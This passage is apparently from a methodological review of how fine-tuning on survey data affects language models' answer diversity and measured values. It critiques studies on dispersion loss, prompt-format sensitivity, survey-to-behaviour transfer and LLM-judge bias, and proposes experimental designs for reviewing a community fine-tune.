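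The human answers are also getting old. Fieldwork for wave 7 of the WVS ran from 2017 to 2022, and it was still the latest wave when Wedgwood and colleagues wrote in July 2026. Some questions are dated too. One OpinionQA item is about what had changed since President Trump was elected, which a model could now take to mean either of two elections. If a fine-tuned model's answers differ from those of a 2018 sample, the reason may be that the community's views have changed since then. Old fieldwork matters less when comparing two models, provided the question still makes sense.

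The surveys cover topics unevenly. OpinionQA has 73 questions about guns and four about abortion. Most of GlobalOpinionQA concerns politics and policy or particular regions and countries. Wedgwood and colleagues left out questions about local neighbourhoods, local institutions, national parties and personal well-being, because such questions don't apply across countries or make little sense for a model. Those reasons are sensible, but a community may care about these subjects. Neither survey asks whether a person on parole should call a lawyer before a parole officer, so a fine-tuned model could always or never advise calling the lawyer first without changing its survey score. The reviewer has to write extra questions about whatever the community said it wanted.

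Finally, a model may have trained on the survey questions and answers. The *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA* accompanies a public file that contains the questions and the human answers, and WVS questions have been in circulation for decades. This doesn't prove that any given model trained on them. A model that did would benefit most when predicting a country's answers, since it could recall the published percentages. Its default answers would be less affected, and because a fine-tune inherits its base model's exposure to the survey, the effect of that exposure largely cancels out when the two are compared. The exception is a community that trained its model on the survey questions, whether by accident or to make the model look good. The reviewer can check for this by adding unpublished questions on the same topics. If the fine-tune differs from its base on the published questions but hardly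 at all on the new ones, it probably learned its answers from the survey questions in its training data.

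## What happens when models are fine-tuned on survey answers

Some researchers deliberately train models on survey answers, most of them to simulate the people surveyed. A model that could predict how Nigerians would answer a new question would save the cost of asking them. A community might instead train on survey answers to give a model its members' views. In both cases it matters whether the tuned model preserves the disagreement among those people or replaces it with one typical answer, as fine-tune B did in the invented example.

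### More accurate, with half the spread

Ziaei trained models on 15 WVS questions and kept six others for testing. The training data came from respondents in twelve countries, with up to 100,000 answers per model. Each answer came with a persona of about 60 words that gave the respondent's age, sex, country and religion and described how traditional and trusting they were. The model had to pick the answer that this person gave. Ziaei then tested eleven models without survey training and five survey-tuned ones on 10,000 pairs of a respondent and an unseen question, at temperature zero.

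The five tuned models came from three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning made the respondent's answer more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised the probability of the respondent's answer relative to a different answer that someone else had given. In reinforcement learning, the model tried answers and received a reward for each. The table shows the results, with the Wasserstein-1 distance in scale steps.

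| Model and survey training | Accuracy | Wasserstein-1 | Dispersion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B, none | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Tulu 3 70B, DPO | 57.9% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, none | 38.4% | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, supervised | 52.9% | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, DPO | 53.0% | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, reward for the exact answer | 38.6% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, reward for common answers | 47.5% | 0.84 | 0.21 |

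Fine-tuning raised the best model's accuracy by 8.2 points, but left its answers with half the spread of the human ones. Always giving each question's most common answer scores 52.6%, and the tuned model did only 5.3 points better, even though it had 70 billion parameters and a profile of every respondent. The Wasserstein-1 distance also fell, so the tuned model's answers were closer to the human ones overall, despite being too uniform.

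Part of the conflict between accuracy and spread is arithmetic. In one Pew question about spending on education, 54% of Americans call it a top priority, 34% important, 8% a lower priority and 4% something the government shouldn't do. A model that answered in these proportions would match a randomly chosen American 41% of the time, while one that always answered "top priority" would match 54% of the time. Selecting models by accuracy therefore favors uniform answers.

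Most of the narrowing in the model's answers happened before any survey training. Tulu 3 is a series of models built on Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 70B, with a version published after each training stage. The pretrained model had a dispersion ratio of 1.22, meaning its answers varied more than the humans' did. The first stage, supervised instruction tuning, lowered the ratio to 0.59 and raised accuracy by 0.9 points. A reviewer who compared the survey-tuned model with the pretrained one would report a drop of 0.72 in the ratio, but only 0.14 of that came from training on survey answers.

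The losses also varied by country. The best model kept between 70% and 87% of the spread in five Western countries, but 16% in Ethiopia and 11% in Nigeria. This gap was absent in the pretrained model, appeared with instruction tuning and widened with survey training. The gap isn't inevitable, though, since the Qwen models showed hardly any at any stage.

One question asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. The best model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents, while the average Kenyan answer was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. GPT-4o did the same without survey training, so the cause may be the developers' earlier alignment training. Giving the same answer for everyone is an error when a model is simulating respondents, but many people would want an assistant to answer "never".

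### Can sampling bring the spread back?

At temperature zero, the model gives one answer per persona, so all the spread comes from differences between personas. Real people with the same profile disagree a lot. Ziaei estimates that even the best possible single guess for each persona would have a dispersion ratio of only about 0.31, which means that the profiles account for roughly a tenth of the variance in human answers. A model that makes one good guess per profile therefore can't reach a ratio of 1. Nigeria's ratio of 0.11 is still low compared with the 0.31 that the best guesses for Nigerians would give.

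Sampling at temperature 1 draws answers in proportion to the model's probabilities, so it would show whether a model had learned how much people with the same profile disagree. When Ziaei sampled the tuned Tulu model this way, only 3.7% of the answers changed and the ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51. The model therefore gave its most likely answer a probability of about 96% on average. For the DPO version of Qwen, 7.1% of the answers changed and the ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.65.

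This is good evidence that the two DPO models had little hidden disagreement to recover. It doesn't show that survey training removed such disagreement, because Ziaei didn't run the same sweep on the models before that training. The sweep also didn't include the model with supervised fine-tuning or temperatures above 1.

A model's answers can become more spread out without getting much closer to human answers. When Ziaei replaced a random 5% of the tuned Tulu's answers with those of the untuned Qwen, which was far less accurate, the ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62. The distance to the human answers fell only from 0.54 to 0.51.

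### Fourteen countries and almost one answer

In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) found a much larger loss with supervised fine-tuning. They trained six open-weight models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on the answers of 20 WVS respondents from each of 14 countries. They then tested the models on 80 other respondents per country with the same 31 questions, again using personas and a temperature of zero.

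Their two scores use the same measure of similarity between answers. If a question has K ordered options, the similarity between answers a and b is 1 − |a − b|/(K − 1). If the options have no order, the similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. The alignment score is the average similarity between the model's answer and the real respondent's. The diversity score is the average of 1 minus the similarity between the model's answers to the same question for personas from different countries. Both scores are scaled to run from 0 to 100.

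Fine-tuning raised alignment in all six models, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points. It also reduced diversity, from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11 in every model and to 0.5 in one version of Gemma 2. The human respondents' diversity was 37.9. Leaving the United States and Australia out of the training data made little difference, so the models were not applying those two countries' answers to the others.

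Zhang and colleagues infer that the tuned models give identical answers in more than 90% of cases. The score doesn't imply that, because answers that differ slightly count as mostly similar. If 30% of the pairs differed by one step on a four-point scale and the rest matched, the score would be 10.

They calculated two further statistics to see how the answers had shifted. The majority choice rate is the share of a model's answers that match the most common human choice. It was about 40% before fine-tuning and between 46% and 58% afterwards, compared with 50% for humans. The choice pool size is the number of different options a model picks for a question. Humans used 3.61 on average, while the models used 2.1 to 2.7 before fine-tuning and 1.1 to 1.7 afterwards.

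In Zhang and colleagues' figures, the tuned models settled on nearly one answer per question, but it was the most popular answer only about half the time. This only partly supports their conclusion that the models anchor to the majority. Three of the twelve tuned models stayed below the human majority rate, and a model that always gave the most popular answer would have a rate near 100%.

On a question about trust in people of another nationality, for example, 53.8% of the humans said they trust such people somewhat, but nearly all the tuned models always answered "do not trust very much". Zhang and colleagues suggest that this option is a safe middle choice because it is close to most human answers. But by their own similarity measure, it would score 0.74 on average, below the majority answer's 0.79.

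The training data may be a better explanation. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose respondents with varied answers, and on four-option questions each option accounted for 21% to 29% of the training examples. When options are almost tied, a model at temperature zero always picks the one slightly ahead, which need not be the population's favourite.

Using temperature zero also limits what the main result shows. A supervised model could learn the right proportions for every persona and still score near zero on diversity if the same option were slightly more likely than the others for most personas. The untuned models' higher scores might then be partly noise. Sampling the same models at temperature 1 would settle this.

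### Is low rank the cause?

Zhang and colleagues suspect a deeper cause, the low-rank simplicity bias. Neural networks tend to learn solutions in which their internal activity varies along only a few independent directions (the rank is the number of these directions). If fine-tuning has few directions available, it might encode what most respondents share and lose the rest.

To test this, they looked at neurons in the feed-forward parts of each model, where researchers think much of its knowledge is stored. For each question they listed the 100 most active neurons in every layer, then merged the lists across questions. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons on a model's original list remained on it after training. For most models, there were less than half as many newly active neurons as neurons on the original list, and for Qwen 2.5 a quarter as many.

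So the tuned models relied on fewer neurons, and mostly on different ones. This is weak evidence for the low-rank explanation, because the number of neurons doesn't determine the rank. A thousand neurons that always rise and fall together have rank 1, while ten that vary independently have rank 10. The merged list also reflects variety across questions, whereas the flattening concerns different personas answering the same question. And the flattening could be the reason fewer neurons are used, since a model that has learned to give every persona the same answer has less to compute.

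There was also no placebo fine-tune, so learning to reply with a single digit might replace as many neurons as learning about cultures. The overlap was similarly low whichever countries were in the training data. Zhang and colleagues say that the analysis is not a rigorous causal test. A better test would measure the rank of the activations directly across personas, then check whether changing it restores the diversity.

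### What the training method rewards

Some training methods reward uniform answers, which is a simpler explanation for at least part of the loss of variety. Supervised fine-tuning does not, in principle. If people choose option i with share p_i and the model gives it probability q_i, the average training loss is −Σ p_i log q_i. This is lowest when q equals p, whether the model trains on the shares or on many individual answers. Squared error does drive a model towards the average answer for each persona, but Ziaei attributes this effect to the log loss above.

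DPO, by contrast, can push a model far beyond the split in the survey answers. Suppose people with the same profile split 60 to 40 between two options. The DPO loss is lowest when the tuned model's odds equal the base model's odds multiplied by (60/40)^(1/β), where β is a setting that limits how far training can move the model. Ziaei used β = 0.05, so the exponent is 20 and the factor is about 3,300. A base model with no preference would end up giving the majority option a 99.97% probability. Training normally stops before that point, but it moves the model in that direction. In Ziaei's results for Qwen, the ratio fell by 0.11 with DPO and by 0.05 with supervised fine-tuning.

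Training on the human proportions doesn't keep a model's answers varied if the reward favors the most popular answer. In one of Ziaei's reinforcement learning runs, the reward for an answer was its share of responses in the respondent's country divided by the share of the most popular answer. On the question about education spending, a model that always answered "top priority" would get a reward of 1, while one that answered in the human proportions would average 0.77. The dispersion ratio fell to 0.21 in this run.

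Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on OpinionQA data without personas. For each question, the target was the share of Americans who chose each option, and the loss favoured matching those shares. On questions the model had not seen in training, the average Wasserstein-1 distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13.

A model that gives only one answer per question would be unlikely to get that close. On the education question, its distance would be at least 0.62 steps, or 0.21 of the scale. Jo reports no dispersion ratio, so the answers may still be somewhat too narrow or too even, but a general collapse is unlikely. The result is also evidence, at least for one national population, against the idea that fine-tuning has too little capacity to represent disagreement.

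It is less clear how much the model learned about American opinion. Jo also applied a single temperature, chosen to fit the human data, to all of the untrained model's answers. This reduced the distance to 0.17, more than half of the improvement, without changing which option the model ranked as most probable. The trained model also became less certain and less accurate on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with one right answer per question. It seems to have learned in part to spread its probability over the answer letters, whatever the question.

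### How far the training reaches

The same doubt affects Jo's test of transfer between subjects. Training on one topic improved the model on nearly all the others. The improvement was especially large on trust in institutions after training on politics or COVID-19. Jo suggests that opinions on these subjects are related, but the model would also improve on all topics if it had learned only to spread its probabilities across the answers. A placebo test, with the answer proportions shuffled among the questions, could distinguish these two explanations.

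Jo saw no difference between the free-form answers of the original model and those of the model trained on OpinionQA. The test used eight prompts, on topics including the death penalty and universal healthcare, with 100 replies to each. The comparison was informal, but it suggests that training on answer letters can improve a survey score without affecting what the model writes. A separate model, which Jo trained on short answers from a television quiz, changed more visibly and told jokes without the punchline.

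In *DiverValue-Bench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report larger gains from a different kind of data. They had GPT-4o use PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on conversations with language models, to write questions, each with one answer that suited a user's stated preferences and one that didn't. They then trained LoRA adapters on these answer pairs with DPO. The score for users not in the training data rose from about 27% to between 78% and 89%, but the score on an outside benchmark rose by only one to two points, to at most 22%.

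For their main score, Liang and colleagues measure the share of pairs in which the model favours the suitable answer by more than a set margin, then average that share over six margins from 0 to 8 in average log-probability per token. A model that always preferred the right answer, but only slightly, would score 17%. The best model's 89% means that, in at least about a third of the pairs, it made the unsuitable answer some 3,000 times less probable per token than the suitable one. Because the score rewards certainty, it can't show whether disagreement survives fine-tuning. The seven "values" also include fluency, creativity and helpfulness, which are mostly qualities of writing. A reviewer can conclude from the study that a large gain on a community's own test material may shrink to almost nothing elsewhere.

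Czolgowski and Iyasele came closest to training for one group. They trained Bielik on five American groups, the ones it had matched worst on the importance of God. None of the 1,180 training examples was about religion. Each gave only the group's most common answer, so the data contained no disagreement within a group. After training, the average distance for the five groups fell from 0.34 to 0.28 of the scale, and the match improved for all five.

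Czolgowski and Iyasele see this as cultural knowledge transferring to a new subject. Other results make that doubtful. Among the 12 other American groups, the model's match improved for six and worsened for six, as one would expect if the adapter had learned nothing about Americans in general. Training mainly made the model give higher numbers for all groups, which explains why it moved closer to the Slovak groups and further from the Chinese ones. After training, the five worst-matched groups all consisted of older Chinese people.

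They also trained Qwen3-4B on five Chinese groups, and the results got worse for four of them. In the example they publish, the model's answers about the importance of God moved towards "very important", away from those of the largely secular Chinese respondents. Training on American and Chinese answers therefore seems to have raised the importance of God in both cases, although in different models. This may be a side effect of the training format, and without a placebo it's impossible to say how much of Bielik's improvement came from American values.

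### What applies to a community fine-tune

Ziaei, and separately Zhang and colleagues, each trained one model on survey answers from many countries and had it answer questions as different personas. A community fine-tuned model serves one group, and a reviewer wants to know how it answers without a persona.

The arithmetic applies to any group. A community that scores its model by how often it matches individual members should first calculate the score for always giving the most common answer, and should also report the spread of answers. The effects of the training method also follow from the formulas, so DPO with a low β and training only on the most common answers are both risky when the model needs to reflect disagreement. A community that starts from an instruction-tuned model should expect a narrow range of answers even before its own fine-tuning. Santurkar and colleagues found the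 same narrowness with questions that assigned no persona, so it doesn't depend on role-play.

The diversity score from the fourteen-country study measures whether a model answers differently for Nigerians and Australians, which a congregation may not need its model to do. A fall in that score would be a side effect worth reporting, but it would not mean that the model misrepresents the congregation.

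A Nigerian community's own model might keep more than 11% of the spread if the loss came from training one model on twelve countries together. The problem would remain if the base model contains too little information about Nigerians. None of the five studies tests which explanation is correct.

An experiment on one community could do this and also test the low-rank explanation. Suppose the members answer 200 questions, and the researcher sets aside 50 for testing. The researcher trains four versions of the same base model on the other 150: one on individual answers, one on DPO pairs, one on only the most common answers, and one on the full proportions. A fifth version, trained on shuffled proportions, is the placebo. Each version needs at least three seeds. The researcher then asks each version the test questions without a persona, 500 times per question at temperature 1.

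If the training method causes the loss of spread, the DPO and most-common-answer versions should become narrow and the other two should not. If fine-tuning can't represent disagreement at all, all four should become narrow. The community's size limits how small a difference the test can detect. With 50 members, a 50% share has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the test could detect a collapse like fine-tune B's but not a slight loss of spread.

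## Whether a shift on a survey is a shift in values

An experiment like this one would show how training changes a model's answers to survey questions. But people rarely ask an assistant survey questions. They ask it for advice, and a congregation that trains a model wants that advice to change. Critics argue that survey answers predict that advice poorly and depend on details unrelated to values.

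### Order, wording and format

In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) put 206 WVS questions to models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used three prompt styles: plain instructions, a reply that already began "Certainly! I would select option", and a solved example about which animal lives in the water. They also reversed the letters, so that "Very important" became D instead of A, and tried other labels such as numbers. The models' preferred answers often changed, even though these variations don't alter the meaning of a question.

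The instability appeared with all three scoring methods: the probability of the answer letter, the probability of the full answer text, and a count of ten sampled replies. The full answer text gave the most stable results. Larger models were also more stable, but that is little help to a community that can only afford to train a small one. Stability also isn't enough, because, as Shen and colleagues point out, a method that gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but would measure nothing.

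In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared the effects of question format with differences between countries. They gave five large models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, listing the options in ascending or descending order and asking for either a number or the option's text. Human answers from 15 countries had a between-country standard deviation of 0.114 of the scale. Changing the order or the reply format often moved a model's answers by more than that. In a simulated hiring task, asking for reasons before the rating also changed the models' preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. A reviewer who tested the base model in one format and the fine-tune in another could therefore find a "shift" as large as a typical difference between countries.

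The standard remedy is to show every option equally often in every position and average the results. This works better for totals than for single questions. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) applied it to a test of social bias in which the model could also answer "unknown". Using one fixed order misstated the overall share of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points, but on 7.8% of the items the model switched between "unknown" and a real answer when only the positions of the options changed. Such errors can average out over 200 questions but still distort the result for a topic with only five.

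The reviewer should report the flip rate, which is the share of questions on which the model's choice changes with the order of the options. Checking whether the model uses all the letters equally often can miss these flips. *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a study of small models, shows that with balanced orders, the unevenness in letter use equals the flip rate multiplied by how unevenly the model uses the letters on the questions where it flips. A model can therefore flip on half the questions and still use every letter equally often, if the flips favour no position.

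Averaging may also show that a model had little preference among the answers. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) collected 3,000 responses per question, shuffling both the order of the answers and their letter labels to separate the effects of the two. In *GYROval*, a test of cultural values, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) cite a finding by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that models' survey answers tended towards random choice after such corrections.

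*GYROval* also provides the best reply to the objection that scores are unstable. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models scenarios with two defensible courses of action and varied the topic and the role the model had to play. For 11 of the models they also varied the language and the temperature. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models kept roughly the same order. By analogy, the sign of a difference between two models is more reliable than its size. But this reply is weaker for a fine-tune and its base, because the two may rank close together, and Didenko and colleagues found that fine-grained ranks were not stable.

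### Forced choices and free answers

Survey questions also make a model take a position that it might not take otherwise. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) made this criticism prominent in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, which studied the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, four degrees of agreement and no neutral option. They found 12 earlier studies that had used the test on language models, ten of which had pressed the models to choose an option.

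Without that pressure, four of the ten models never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model gave one 76% of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95 stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion and 63 argued both sides.

GPT-3.5 and an early Mistral 7B then wrote free text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on each proposition. On 19 of the 62 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. Neither model showed the reverse pattern on any proposition. Paraphrasing the prompt also changed some answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

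Röttger and colleagues report that the free answers were generally more right-leaning and libertarian. But all 19 changes went from agreement to disagreement, which looks more like an effect of format than 19 separate changes of opinion. If so, their political direction depends on how the test words its propositions.

Those models date from 2023, but Khan and colleagues found a similar problem in GPT-4o. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier concluded that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues also got a ranking of 11 countries when they used a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added one, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison and the ranking disappeared. The forced answers may still reflect a slight lean, as a tie-breaker would, but they can't show how much it matters.

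*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent basis for large comparisons, citing evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. It reasonably limits its conclusions to positions on the test. But questionnaires that share a format can also share that format's biases, so agreement between them is weak evidence of how models would answer in their own words.

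*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested the connection directly by giving models the same 5,144 situations in three formats. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them, and wrote its own answer. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its top rating to a response about support and financial advice, but a different response won all eight of its pairwise comparisons, and the model's own answer focused on legal options and safety.

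Ratings predicted choices. Of 35 model configurations, 17 gave usable data, and the median one chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, with ties counted as half. Ten of the 17 passed every statistical check. Free answers matched the ratings less well. Chetvergov and colleagues scored the answers on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, achievement and conformity, and compared the resulting rankings. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.43 between ratings and free answers, and only 0.04 between a standard values questionnaire and free answers.

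Some of that drop is probably measurement error, because scoring programs disagreed about individual texts and human annotators agreed only moderately. The models' answers were not random, however. In all 17 configurations with enough data for the test, the model later chose its own free answer over the prepared alternatives, though it may have done so only because the answer was in its own style.

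### From answers to conduct

Even a stable survey answer can be a poor predictor of what a model does. Shen and colleagues wrote scenarios in which someone's values would affect their choice, such as whether to take in elderly parents-in-law, and had the models rate opposing actions. The correlation between survey answers and action ratings was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that eight open-weight models assigned to prepared replies to 104 real queries. Each query had five replies, which earlier research had linked to Schwartz's values through human ratings. Two versions of a values questionnaire ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between the longer version and the reply probabilities was 0.31. Among people, questionnaire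 scores did predict which replies they identified with, so the two instruments are at least somewhat related.

One explanation is that questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure. When Song and colleagues asked models which value an item tested, the models scored an average of 0.69 out of 1 on the longer values questionnaire and 0.09 on the realistic replies. After the researchers rewrote the items to be less obvious, the intended trait explained 24% of the variation in answers to a personality questionnaire, down from 49%. On the values questionnaire, the share explained fell from 53% to 43%, which was not a statistically significant change.

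Their most relevant result for fine-tuning comes from four pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning changed both the questionnaire answers and the reply probabilities, but different values rose and fell in each. The average similarity between the two patterns of change was −0.10, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Noise in the replies doesn't explain this, because the changes in reply probabilities had a similarity of 0.78 across the four pairs. But four pairs is a small sample, and instruction tuning doesn't aim at a particular value.

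### Training on ratings, testing on conflicts

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, did try to change particular values. They wrote 594 descriptions of Schwartz's ten values. For example, one description for achievement is of a person who sets ambitious goals and works hard to reach them. They used several question templates to turn the descriptions into 16,000 training examples. They recorded each model's own rating of every description from 1 to 6, changed the ratings for one value to 1, kept the rest, and trained a LoRA adapter on the result. They repeated this for each value on three models. The control was a model trained the same way on its own unchanged ratings, which makes it a good placebo fine-tune.

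The main test of transfer used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, someone who has got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A model that gives security a high priority should side with the poster, and one that gives it a low priority should blame them. GPT-4o labelled each post with a value and the expected verdicts, and two people who checked 290 posts found most labels reasonable.

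The score, called probability gain, is the rise in the low-commitment verdict's probability, minus the rise in the high-commitment verdict's probability, plus half the rise in the remaining verdict's probability. Moving one percentage point from the high-commitment verdict to the low-commitment one therefore adds two points to the score. In the table, the two rating columns are averages over all ten values. The probability gain is an average over the seven values with enough posts, and the last two columns give it for conformity alone.

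| Model | Fall in target rating | Change in other ratings | Probability gain | Gain for conformity | Conformity after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 2.26 | 0.31 | 5.1 | −3.6 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.39 | 0.56 | 10.6 | −2.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.57 | 0.18 | 18.5 | −3.0 | 2.0 |

The ratings fell by more than two points on descriptions the models had not seen in training, so survey answers are easy to change. The transfer was positive but modest. Qwen's average of 18.5 corresponds to about nine percentage points of probability moving from one verdict to the other. Security accounts for more than half of the total, and without it the average would be 9.5.

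The size of the survey shift didn't predict the transfer to behaviour. In Qwen, the ratings for security and conformity each fell by about three points, but the gain was 60.7 for security and −3.0 for conformity. Nie and colleagues suspected that the wording was the cause, because most of the conformity descriptions were about following rules or showing restraint. When they rewrote these to describe active behaviour, the gain became positive in all three models. Rewriting the descriptions of three other values in the opposite direction reduced the gain, which fell from 14.6 to −11.8 for universalism in Qwen. If rephrasing the training data can reverse the effect on behaviour, the drop in ratings is weak evidence that the value has changed.

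A model that had merely become quicker to blame everyone would also have a high probability gain on any value for which blame is usually the low-commitment verdict. Running the security model on posts about other values would test for this.

In a second test, the models played text adventure games by choosing numbered actions, and were told to score as many points as possible. Lowering achievement reduced the game score in all three models. Lowering power gave mixed results, perhaps because the survey descriptions covered legitimate influence and wealth, while the benchmark counts power-seeking and harmful side effects. Neither test involved free text, where Project Tapestry found no significant change after its cultural training.

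### What cancels in a before-and-after comparison

Much of this criticism concerns the absolute position of a single model. A reviewer of a community fine-tune wants to know how far it differs from its base model, and subtracting one result from the other removes any bias that affects both equally. However, fine-tuning can also change the bias.

In this invented example, a statement about duties towards parents has two options, agree and disagree. In a share b of its replies, a model picks whichever option is listed first. In the rest, it responds to the content and agrees with probability c. It therefore agrees in (1 − b)c + b of its replies when "agree" is listed first and (1 − b)c when it is listed last. Fine-tune C differs from the base model only in c, its view of the statement, and fine-tune D only in having a higher b.

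| | c | b | "Agree" first | "Agree" last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Fine-tune C | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tune D | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.445 |

C and D look almost identical when "agree" comes first, but when it comes last, C's share of "agree" answers again rises by 0.16 while D's falls by 0.10. The shared bias cancels for C, except that it shrinks the true change of 0.20 to 0.16, because a fifth of the replies ignore the content. Averaging the two orders still gives D a false shift of 0.025, because answers chosen by position pull the average towards one half. In this simple model, the gap between the two orders equals b, and dividing the "agree last" share by 1 − b gives c.

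Refusals can also make a model's values appear to shift when they haven't. Suppose the base model agrees in 42 of 100 replies and disagrees in 58. A fine-tuned model with the same views refuses in 30 of the cases where it would have disagreed, so it agrees in 42 of its remaining 70 replies, or 60%. The reviewer can count all the refusals first as disagreement and then as agreement, which gives a range of 42% to 72%. That range includes the base model's 42%, so these replies are not evidence of a change. Shen and colleagues split unusable replies equally among the options, which here would give 57%.

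Changes in how well a model follows the answer format are just as misleading. In Röttger and colleagues' unforced test, Mistral's own instruction-tuned model gave valid answers 76% of the time, and Zephyr, another model built on Mistral, gave none. Reading letter probabilities avoids unusable replies but can measure the wrong token, because some models put a space before the letter, which makes it a different token. Shen and colleagues found that this mistake could change the answer to more than half the questions. Fine-tuning that changed only the spacing could therefore look like a large change in values.

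Survey answers can also shift because a fine-tuned model has become more inclined to agree with any statement, or better at recognising what a question tests. In Song and colleagues' four model pairs, instruction tuning raised the share of variation explained by the intended value from 42% to 61% on the original items, but not on the less obvious ones. Comparison with a placebo fine-tune removes such effects only if the placebo training produces them to the same degree.

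### What a survey shift has to survive

Suppose a congregation's model has moved towards agreement on duties to parents. Before testing it, the reviewer should write down which questions and formats will count, as Khan and colleagues recommend, because a reviewer with enough formats to choose from can reach almost any conclusion.

The shift should then keep its sign in both option orders, across several paraphrases, and with and without a neutral option, and its average should exceed the placebo's. Two orders, five paraphrases and two scales make 20 versions of each question. With 25 answers per version, that is 500 per question, as many as Williams and colleagues collected for a single version. Adding versions is more useful here than repeating the same one. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from one repeat to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from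 0.347 to 0.365.

Reversed statements test whether the model has just become more agreeable. If it now agrees more that adult children should follow their parents' wishes because its values have shifted, it should agree less that they should decide for themselves. The result also has to hold however the reviewer counts refusals.

A shift that passes these tests is good evidence that the model's answers to such questions have changed. To count as evidence of changed values, it should also appear where the wording doesn't name the value. For example, the reviewer can give both models a scenario in which a daughter has a job offer abroad and her parents want her to stay, have them rate and choose between responses, and then compare the advice they give in their own words. If only the survey answers moved, the claim should be limited to survey answers. It should also be limited to the topic tested.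 Khan and colleagues found that, for both people and models, one or two cultural dimensions were hardly better than chance at predicting how countries group on all six, so a shift on family duties doesn't show that a model has become more traditional in general.

The situations are worth testing even if the survey shows no shift, because in Song and colleagues' model pairs, tuning changed the replies in a consistent way that the questionnaire did not detect.

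## Free-form answers, and value shifts nobody intended

Free-form advice has no option letters to count, so a judge has to read each reply and decide what position it takes. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used a second language model as the judge. The paper studied when models acquire their values during training, but the method works for any two models, including a community fine-tune and its base.

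### From a reply to a stance

The questions come from PRISM, for which people in 75 countries wrote 8,100 prompts touching on values. GPT-4o rephrased the prompts as questions, and software grouped them by meaning into 22 clusters. Bhatia and colleagues kept 11 topics on which people clearly disagree, such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. GPT-4o then filtered out questions that didn't involve a value judgement, and the researchers drew 50 at random from each topic, for a total of 550.

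Each model answers every question five times at temperature 0.7, in at most 256 tokens. GPT-4o then classifies each reply as "support", "neutral" or "oppose", given the question and the name of the topic. The researchers take the probability of each label and rescale the three to add up to 1, so an ambiguous reply might count as 0.7 support and 0.3 neutral. Averaging these probabilities over the replies and questions gives the model's stance distribution v for the topic.

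Drift magnitude is the change in the share of one stance s:

M_s = v_after(s) − v_before(s)

The three magnitudes for a topic add up to zero, and half the sum of their absolute values is the total variation distance. Drift time is the fraction of training steps a stance takes to come within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest share. Calculating drift time requires copies of the model saved during training, so a reviewer who gets only the finished fine-tune can measure the magnitudes but not the drift time.

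### What 92% agreement leaves open

Two of the authors checked 100 replies and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them. Given sampling error alone, the true figure could be between about 85% and 96%, and the sample has only about nine replies for each of the 11 topics. They also seem to have checked GPT-4o's readings instead of labelling the replies blind, which makes agreement more likely.

Agreement also depends on who rates the replies. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two students rated 100 replies on a five-point scale. GPT-4.1 gave the same rating as one student 80% of the time and as the other 62%, while the students agreed with each other 56% of the time.

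In a comparison between a fine-tuned model and its base, the direction of the judge's errors matters more than their number. Suppose a congregation fine-tunes a model, and 70% of replies about abortion are neutral both before and after. Religious phrases appear in 60% of the fine-tuned model's neutral replies and 5% of the base's. If the judge misclassifies a fifth of the neutral replies with religious phrases as opposing abortion, it adds 8.4 percentage points of opposition to the fine-tuned model and 0.7 to the base. This creates a false shift of 7.7 points, even though the judge classifies nearly 92% of the fine-tuned model's replies correctly.

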